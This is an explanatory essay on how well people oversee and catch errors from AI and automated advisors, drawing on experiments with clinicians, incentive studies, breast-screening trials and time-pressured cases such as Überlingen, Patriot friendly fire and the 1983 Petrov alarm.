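An overseer who overrates an advisor may lose more from checking less than they gain from better advice. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited time among projects. As the AI gets better, the worker spends less effort on each project and completes more of them. Total performance always improves if the worker judges the AI correctly, and improves more slowly if they underrate it. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI lowers total performance.

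Lijo's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an advisor errs in 10% of drafts, each uncaught mistake wastes ten hours, and the overseer knows this. The overseer checks each draft for about 12 minutes and lets 0.85% of drafts through with a mistake. A new version then errs in 5% of drafts, but after reading the publicity the overseer believes the rate is 0.5%. That is below the threshold, so they stop checking, and 5% of drafts go through with a mistake. Counting checking, repairs and uncaught mistakes, the average time lost per draft rises from about 18 minutes to 30, even though the advisor errs half as often.

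Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with 181 professional recruiters may be a case of a better AI leading to worse decisions. The recruiters evaluated 44 job applications for mathematical ability. According to a book by Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, those with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none, because they became careless. Harvard's D^3 Institute also attributes the result to overreliance on the AI. But this is only one experiment, and in the reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with an AI did better on average than people without one.

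### Holding people accountable

Holding people accountable for their decisions raises the personal stakes of an error more cheaply than paying them does. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which people did a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

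The evidence from professional pilots is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots more accountable did not significantly change their performance, but the pilots who said they felt accountable did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reported that students and pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

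Feeling responsible may not have caused the better performance, because conscientious pilots probably both check more and feel more responsible. Professional pilots already answer for the safety of the aircraft, so a researcher's instruction may add little to the responsibility they feel, whereas students start with almost no responsibility for the outcome.

Accountability also seems to have helped students in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated battle with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. The result may not carry over to an advisor that rarely errs, because an aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives people many errors to catch.

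### Paying people to think for themselves

People might accept an AI's answer even when they could do better, because working out their own takes effort. Suppose they value that effort at g, and the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one totals S. Someone with no other motives will do the work only if their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than g/S. If the effort is worth 1 penny and S is 6 pence, they will accept the AI's answer unless they are at least 17 percentage points more likely to be right. If S is 60 pence, the gap is under 2 points. Higher stakes should therefore reduce excessive reliance on the AI.

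Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) derive this rule in *When Thinking Pays Off*, but their experiment tested a different remedy. They asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had classified the image themselves when the AI was not confident. The maximum earnings were £1.80 in every group, so the experiment did not vary the overall stakes.

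| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images classified | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer straight away, but some people only pretended to classify images themselves. In the group with a bonus on every image, people chose to classify the image themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some people in the bonus group said they did this for the money.

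Accuracy hardly changed with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report a significant improvement, but it was 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test could not distinguish such a small difference from chance, or the larger gain on images where people were better than the AI. People with the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives about 15.4 right answers for them in five minutes, compared with 16.3 for people without a bonus. The targeted bonus may be useful if each mistake is serious, but not if the aim is to get through as many cases as possible.

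A cash reward made a larger difference in an experiment by Shaw and Nave, who gave people seven short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give a confident wrong answer about half the time. In the first study, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, and those who consulted it accepted four in five of its wrong answers.

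In a later study with 450 people, half got a 20-cent bonus and immediately learned whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%.

This study can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. The feedback may have mattered more, because people who learn after every puzzle whether they were right will soon notice that the chatbot is often wrong. An overseer whose advisor errs in 1% of cases would get almost no feedback showing an error in seven puzzles, so only the bonus could make them check.

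### Do high stakes help on their own?

The most direct evidence that stakes matter comes from five studies in which 731 people looked for the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. How often they accepted its wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow and how much money they could earn. Lijo cites this work, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), as showing that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. Weighing the two is how people should behave under the checking rule, though the sums were small and the sessions short.

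Two studies of professionals do not show that high stakes alone make people catch more of an advisor's errors. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed more cancers in routine work than in a test session, even though the stakes were higher with real patients. Cancers were also much rarer in routine work, and the higher stakes did not make up for that. In Mosier and colleagues' study, pilots who were made more accountable did not perform significantly better.

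High stakes can also change which advice people follow without making them better at judging it. Angelova and colleagues found that upcoming elections had this effect on bail judges. A judge may lose votes for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but probably not for detaining a harmless person. This gives judges a strong reason to avoid releasing the wrong person, and accepting the algorithm's advice to detain is an easy way to do that.

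## How well do clinicians catch an AI advisor's errors?

Medicine has the largest body of controlled evidence on professionals with AI advisors. Clinicians face high stakes every day, but high stakes alone did not make pilots or radiologists catch more errors. In experiments where the advice is deliberately wrong, clinicians usually follow much of it. But in large trials with real patients, clinicians with an AI found more cancers and precancerous growths than clinicians without one.

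The first major review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), found that most studies of computer advice reported better decisions overall but often overlooked the new errors that the advice introduced. In one study, clinicians dropped a correct decision in favour of wrong advice in 6% of cases. Whether that rate is high depends on how often the advice was wrong. If it was wrong in 12% of cases, clinicians gave up a correct decision half the times they received wrong advice.

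*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found that people followed wrong advice even when they had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, by contrast, people missed failures mainly when they had other jobs to do. Clinicians may look at evidence that the advice is wrong and still follow the advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* calls this "looking-but-not-seeing" and reports that training, exposure to failures and prompts to verify had done little to prevent it.

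### Nurses and a misleading prediction

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods describe their test of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten real past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient. Participants always saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency care, the AI's notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

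The researchers scored participants on how well their concern separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's best predictions and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones.

The score can fall by more than 100% because it is the difference between participants' average concern for emergencies and for patients who are not in danger. If participants without AI average 7 for emergencies and 4 for the other patients, the gap is 3 points. A 60% improvement widens it to 4.8, a 100% fall removes it, and a 120% fall means that participants worry more about the patients who are not in danger.

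An average over all cases can hide the loss from misleading predictions. At the middle of each range, the AI's best predictions produce a gain of 60% and its most misleading ones a loss of 108%. If 90% of cases get the best predictions and 10% get the most misleading ones, the average is a gain of about 43%, and it stays positive until more than a third of the predictions are misleading. If a loss of judgment does ten times as much harm as an equal gain does good, the AI becomes harmful on average once about 5% are misleading.

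The nurses easily handled some cases that the AI struggled with when they worked without it, but they misjudged those cases too when shown a misleading prediction. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones.

The AI's notes on the data did not solve the problem. Shown alone, they had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which overwhelmed any effect of the notes even when the data did not support the prediction.

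Most participants were undergraduates, and they rated their concern rather than deciding whether to call a doctor. The researchers chose cases to cover a wide range of AI performance, so the results show how much damage a bad prediction can do but not how often that happens on a ward.

### Radiologists and a wrong suggestion

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. They rated each image on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The researchers made the suggested rating right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

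*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly, which fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The corrective override rate (h) and detrimental override rate (f) can be calculated from these figures.

| Readers | Wrong suggestions corrected (h) | Right suggestions spoilt (f) | h/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 |
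| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 |

When 30% of the suggestions are wrong, overriding raises accuracy only if h/f is above 2.3, where h is how often readers end up with the right category when the suggestion is wrong, and f is how often they end up with a wrong category when the suggestion is right. The very experienced readers were just above that threshold and would have rated about 71% of such a set correctly, compared with 70% for someone who accepted every suggestion. The inexperienced readers, whose h was no higher than their f, would have rated about 62% correctly.

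These figures probably understate how often readers noticed a problem, because someone can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category on the scale. They also compare mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so they do not show how the same people would have done without AI. An AI that errs in 30% of cases is much less accurate than those in clinical use.

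Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without it.

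Clinicians can also go wrong when the AI fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result resembles the finding that novices who had an aid missed more of the cancers it left unmarked.

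In a further experiment, physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they thought the same wrong advice came from an AI or from a human expert, so the AI label may not have caused the drop.

### Good predictions that didn't help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with AI predictions, background information about the patient that the AI did not have, or both. The background information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

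Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, and the AI's output, taken alone, would also multiply them by four. If the two are independent, the odds become 16 to 9, a 64% chance of disease. If the AI is responding to the same shadow, its output adds nothing, and the chance is only 31%.

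When the radiologist and the AI agree, counting their shared evidence twice makes the radiologist too confident. When they disagree and the AI is the better reader, both mistakes leave the radiologist too close to their first view.

Radiologists relied too little on AI in this experiment but followed wrong suggestions in the other. Both results can occur if people move part of the way towards every suggestion without knowing which ones are right, because they will move too far when the AI is wrong and not far enough when it is right. The format of the advice also differed. This experiment gave a probability, which encourages radiologists to combine it with other evidence, while the other gave a suggested category, which is easier to adopt whole.

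Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a person alone or to the AI alone, not to a person with AI help. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. The system correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it.

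Radiologists in routine practice may not behave like those in experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied the use of a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, in patient care. Radiologists' agreement with the tool was asymmetric, changed over time and differed persistently between radiologists. This suggests that they were using their judgment, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

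### Doctors with a language model

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases using ordinary reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians with GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impression.

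The opposite danger is that clinicians follow a model's advice when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

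Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. The doctors with unaltered advice also named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

The averages understate the effect of the wrong advice, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points gives a figure of about 54%. Either way, they resisted wrong advice far more often than most of the mammogram readers. This may be partly because they were free to ignore the advice, and some may never have read the wrong recommendations.

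The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped even though it did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three language models from other families judged the recommendation to be. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

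The traffic light is a second AI advisor that comments on the first. The physicians may have become more careful, or they may just have followed the light. The errors that researchers planted are probably easier for other models to spot than a language model's own mistakes, which similar models may also make.

### Drafts that need a signature

Some hospital software uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages for a doctor to edit and send. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well primary care doctors notice errors in these drafts. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only about a quarter to a third of the doctors dealt with an error properly, depending on the error.

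The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, although a draft may be harder to check than a diagnosis because the reader also has to notice what is missing. Fox and colleagues found that language models do worse. When models checked clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation, they were good at spotting false additions but close to chance at spotting omissions. An organisation that replaces the doctor's review with a second AI may therefore lose the ability to notice omissions.

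Errors are common in this kind of work. A companion study audited 565 notes written by three commercial AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a medical record, and confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of them. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. A doctor who signs such notes sees errors often enough to stay suspicious, unlike one whose advisor errs once in a thousand cases.

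Doctors in real pilot programmes seem wary of AI-drafted messages. They used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. But changing a message's tone counts as an edit, so the figures don't show how many errors the doctors caught.

Individual clinicians cannot detect some of an AI advisor's failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse could dismiss a false alert, but in most sepsis cases she had no alert to consider, and she could not estimate the model's accuracy from her own patients.

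### Marks that a doctor can check

When an AI marks a possible growth during a colonoscopy, the doctor can check the mark by looking more closely, which takes far less work than checking a diagnosis. False alarms are therefore easy to reject, and a correct mark may show the doctor a growth they had overlooked.

Trials with real patients suggest that this works. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it. In another with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The gain in the first trial came mostly from growths smaller than a centimetre. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients went on to develop cancer. The results also don't rule out a loss of skill when the same doctors later work without AI.

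Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening on a much larger scale. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to the country's standard reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results, including interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If the AI made radiologists less vigilant and they missed cancers as a result, interval cancers should become more common.

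| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The trial met its aim of showing that AI did not make interval cancers substantially more common. It did not show that AI reduced them, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond the smallest size category (38 against 48).

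For every 10,000 women, AI-supported reading found about 14 more cancers at screening, but only about two fewer appeared between screenings (interval cancers). Most of the other 12 would presumably have been found at a later screening or never have harmed the woman. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it would rise even if every additional cancer were harmless.

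### Who checks what in breast screening

In MASAI, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, rather than giving a verdict for one person to accept or reject. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. If all the saved readings were second readings, about 12% of mammograms still had two.

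This limits the damage from a wrong score. If the AI gives a healthy woman a 10, she gets an extra reading, and the radiologists can still clear her. A woman with cancer who gets a low score still gets one reading. If each radiologist independently finds 70% of cancers, two together find 91%, so a low score would lower a cancer's chance of detection by 21 percentage points. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave a 10 to 87% of the cancers found at screening. Low scores would therefore affect about 13% of cancers and lower overall detection by less than three points, which better detection of the rest could easily make up.

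Sorting the mammograms also changes how often radiologists see cancer. If the Norwegian share applied in Sweden, about one in 27 mammograms with a score of 10 would show a cancer that standard screening finds, compared with about one in 1,400 of the rest. The prevalence effect suggests that radiologists will be more willing to report a cancer in the first group and less willing in the second. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the same concern about sorting. The second group contains few cancers, but only one radiologist reads each of its mammograms.

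MASAI tested the AI's scores and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, and it did not report how often radiologists corrected the AI. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists with this system can match or beat two radiologists without it, but not that they are good at noticing its mistakes.

Another arrangement hides the AI's opinion from the radiologists until they have given their own. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram this way, and the AI served as an independent third reader. Any mammogram that it scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional double reading. The AI cannot sway the first two readers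 towards a wrong answer, but they still have to read every mammogram. The people in the conference still have to accept or reject the AI's flags, but only for a small share of mammograms.

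## What has happened when there were only minutes or seconds to decide?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's advice can usually look at the scan again or ask a colleague, but pilots, missile crews and early-warning officers sometimes have less than a minute to respond to an automated warning, in a situation they have never met outside training. Three such events are well documented. At Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the warning was right and one crew acted against it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile crews accepted their system's wrong classifications and shot down allied aircraft. In the Soviet Union in 1983, an officer correctly judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false.

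### Climb or descend

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby traffic and, if a collision looks likely, advises one crew to climb and the other to descend.

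BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigator, reconstructs the last minute from recordings.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev starts to descend |
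| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tells the controller that it is descending on TCAS advice |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster; the copilot points this out |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

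The Tupolev's crew had started to follow the controller's instruction to descend when TCAS, their other advisor, contradicted it. After the copilot objected, the pilot at the controls pulled back slightly and the descent stopped getting steeper, but he pushed forward again when the controller repeated the instruction. The copilot was an extra pilot with no official role on that flight, which may have made his objections easier to ignore.

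The controller's instruction was late, but it was not wrong in itself. Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet before they collided. If either had stayed level, the other would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it. The two instructions caused the collision only in combination, and by the time the controller learned that the Boeing was descending, it was too late to do much about it.

Lack of time was only part of the problem. The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's pilots had all received TCAS training, but none had practised whole-flight scenarios in a simulator. The controller was alone because a colleague was resting, which the Swiss air traffic company had tolerated at night for years.

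### Missile crews and friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence missile system. Its main job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. Its software classified each object on the radar, and the operators saw the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

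The Patriot software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Crews fired on both, and three airmen died. The crew that shot down the Tornado had under ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley (2007), *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an assessment for the US Army Research Laboratory. The misclassification itself made the decision urgent, because a missile heading for the battery leaves much less time to respond than a passing aircraft.

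American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were allied aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Patriot units therefore shot down about one flight in 20,000. As with face-recognition alerts, a tiny error rate across everything the system observed produced a large share of wrong alarms because real targets were so rare.

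If those 11 were the only targets the software recommended attacking, the crews would have had to be 4.5 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one for their overrides to reduce errors. They had little information to help them tell the difference. The electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft worked very badly, and a battery was often cut off from other units that might have known what was in the air. Looking at the same icon for ten seconds could not give an operator the missing information.

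Operators could have been more suspicious if they had known where the system was weak. Hawley reports that earlier tests had revealed classification errors, but that the operators' training never covered them. The Patriot units' culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers' skill at keeping track of other aircraft had declined.

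The crews therefore did roughly what the Army had trained them to do. A training system that discouraged checking explains their behavior better than individual complacency does.

### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that monitored Soviet early-warning satellites. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and the system then reported four more. Petrov concluded in under five minutes that the alarm was false.

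Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite detected sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, the satellite and the base had lined up in an unusual way, possibly for the first time since the system became operational. If so, the warning system failed in a condition that nobody had seen before, and its past record was of little help in judging the alarm.

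Petrov also doubted the alert because he believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, and because he knew that the new system had flaws. Invented numbers can illustrate why a small reported attack was evidence of a malfunction. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any night was 1 in 10,000, and that the system never missed an attack but reported a false one on 1 night in 1,000. The odds that an alert was false would then be about 10 to 1. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, while every false alert reported five, the odds that this alert was false would be about 1,000 to 1.

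Another of his reasons was weaker. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) says that the lack of radar confirmation added to his suspicion that the alarm was false. But Forden and colleagues say that ground radar gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. Five minutes after a real launch, the radars would still have had nothing to detect.

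Petrov described his decision as partly a gut feeling. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), a reprint with added material, calls it largely a guess.

Contrary to the popular story, Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button", because the Soviet procedure required several confirmations and, in the end, evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, also argues that launching on a warning was never the Soviet Union's primary plan. Its commanders thought enough missiles would survive a small attack for them to retaliate.

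This makes Petrov's decision easier to defend, because both the odds and the consequences favoured calling the alarm false. His country could still have responded if he had wrongly dismissed a real five-missile attack, whereas wrongly confirming a false one would have added to the pressure on leaders who already feared an American strike.

His superiors did little to encourage others to do the same. They first praised him and promised a reward, then reprimanded him over paperwork, according to RFE/RL.

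### What changed afterwards

Pilots now have to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. The BFU argued for this rule in its report, saying that checking with the controller could use up the time left to avoid a collision and that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply.

The second argument would hold even if pilots had plenty of time. Suppose that each crew follows its advisory with probability a and otherwise does the opposite. The aircraft move apart only if both crews follow their advisories or both do the opposite, which happens with probability

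a² + (1 − a)²

If each crew complies with TCAS 90% of the time, the aircraft move apart in 82% of encounters. At 99% compliance, they do so in 98%. A crew that overrides TCAS for a good reason can still fly into the path of a crew that obeys it, a risk that wouldn't exist if only one person were deciding.

The rule is based on the idea that pilots and controllers contribute earlier, by keeping aircraft apart, and that in the last half-minute predictability matters more than a pilot's judgment. That seems right as long as TCAS is rarely wrong. But people do not always follow the rule. In 2011, a controller near Bern cleared an aircraft onto a path that brought it close to another. One crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. The aircraft passed within 50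 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

By contrast, the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control over firing and training them with confusing scenarios and surprises. The Army also tested a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post, which would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van. Hawley thought it could give decision-makers a better picture of the airspace, but said the Army still had to show that it provided enough extra information quickly enough.

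More control helps only if both conditions hold. A person who must approve each shot but sees only the icon on the screen can slow the system down without making it more accurate. When the Army tested new Patriot software with the Fire Coordination Center, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too common. An Army evaluation concluded that the current training standard did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the upgraded system.

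The Soviet Union instead improved the evidence available to its officers. From 1984 it kept a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the American missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not cause a false alarm in both views. It also changed the software. Petrov had checked the alarm against his knowledge of how a war would probably start, whereas the second satellite provided a check that did not depend on the duty officer having the right intuition.

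### What famous cases leave out

We can't calculate from these events how often people improve on automated warnings, because the events are famous for how they turned out. Investigators study collisions, but pilots who follow a TCAS advisory and land safely rarely make the news. Patriot operators may have correctly rejected other wrong classifications in 2003, but the engagement figures count only the times they fired. Without records of such cases, we can't estimate the corrective override rate (h) or the detrimental override rate (f).

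Petrov's success is also only weak evidence that he could tell true warnings from false ones. No American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every alert would have been right every time. Podvig says false alarms were relatively common. Other officers may have handled some of them just as well but not become famous because those alarms came at less dangerous times.

The lesson can also depend on which cases are studied. The Patriot shootdowns alone might lead someone to conclude that military crews trust automation too much, but crews can also wrongly reject it. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

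### An experiment with 9,000 people

Researchers can use experiments to count cases missing from the historical record, and armed forces increasingly need such experiments. Kahn and colleagues report that the US military used an AI system called Maven to choose targets in its war against Iran, and that commanders received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Before 2026, an American unit of 20 people using Maven reportedly matched the targeting performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war, which leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

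Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

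After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the advisor as extensively tested or still being tested.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was randomly right about half the time, so it must have contradicted about half of the first answers. People therefore accepted at most about 46% of the contradicting advice, much like the participants in the face-matching experiment on time pressure.

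Horowitz and Kahn also scored how much people knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much they had used it. The probability that a person changed their answer after an AI's advice was 20% for those with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On their account, beginners distrust AI, people with some experience rely on it too much, and experienced people rely on it about the right amount.

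The data support the curve more strongly than they support this explanation of it, because a switching rate doesn't show whether the switches were correct. The researchers also didn't assign people to levels of experience, so something else about the experienced group may explain its behaviour. Most participants had low experience scores, so the estimate for the most experienced depends on relatively few people.

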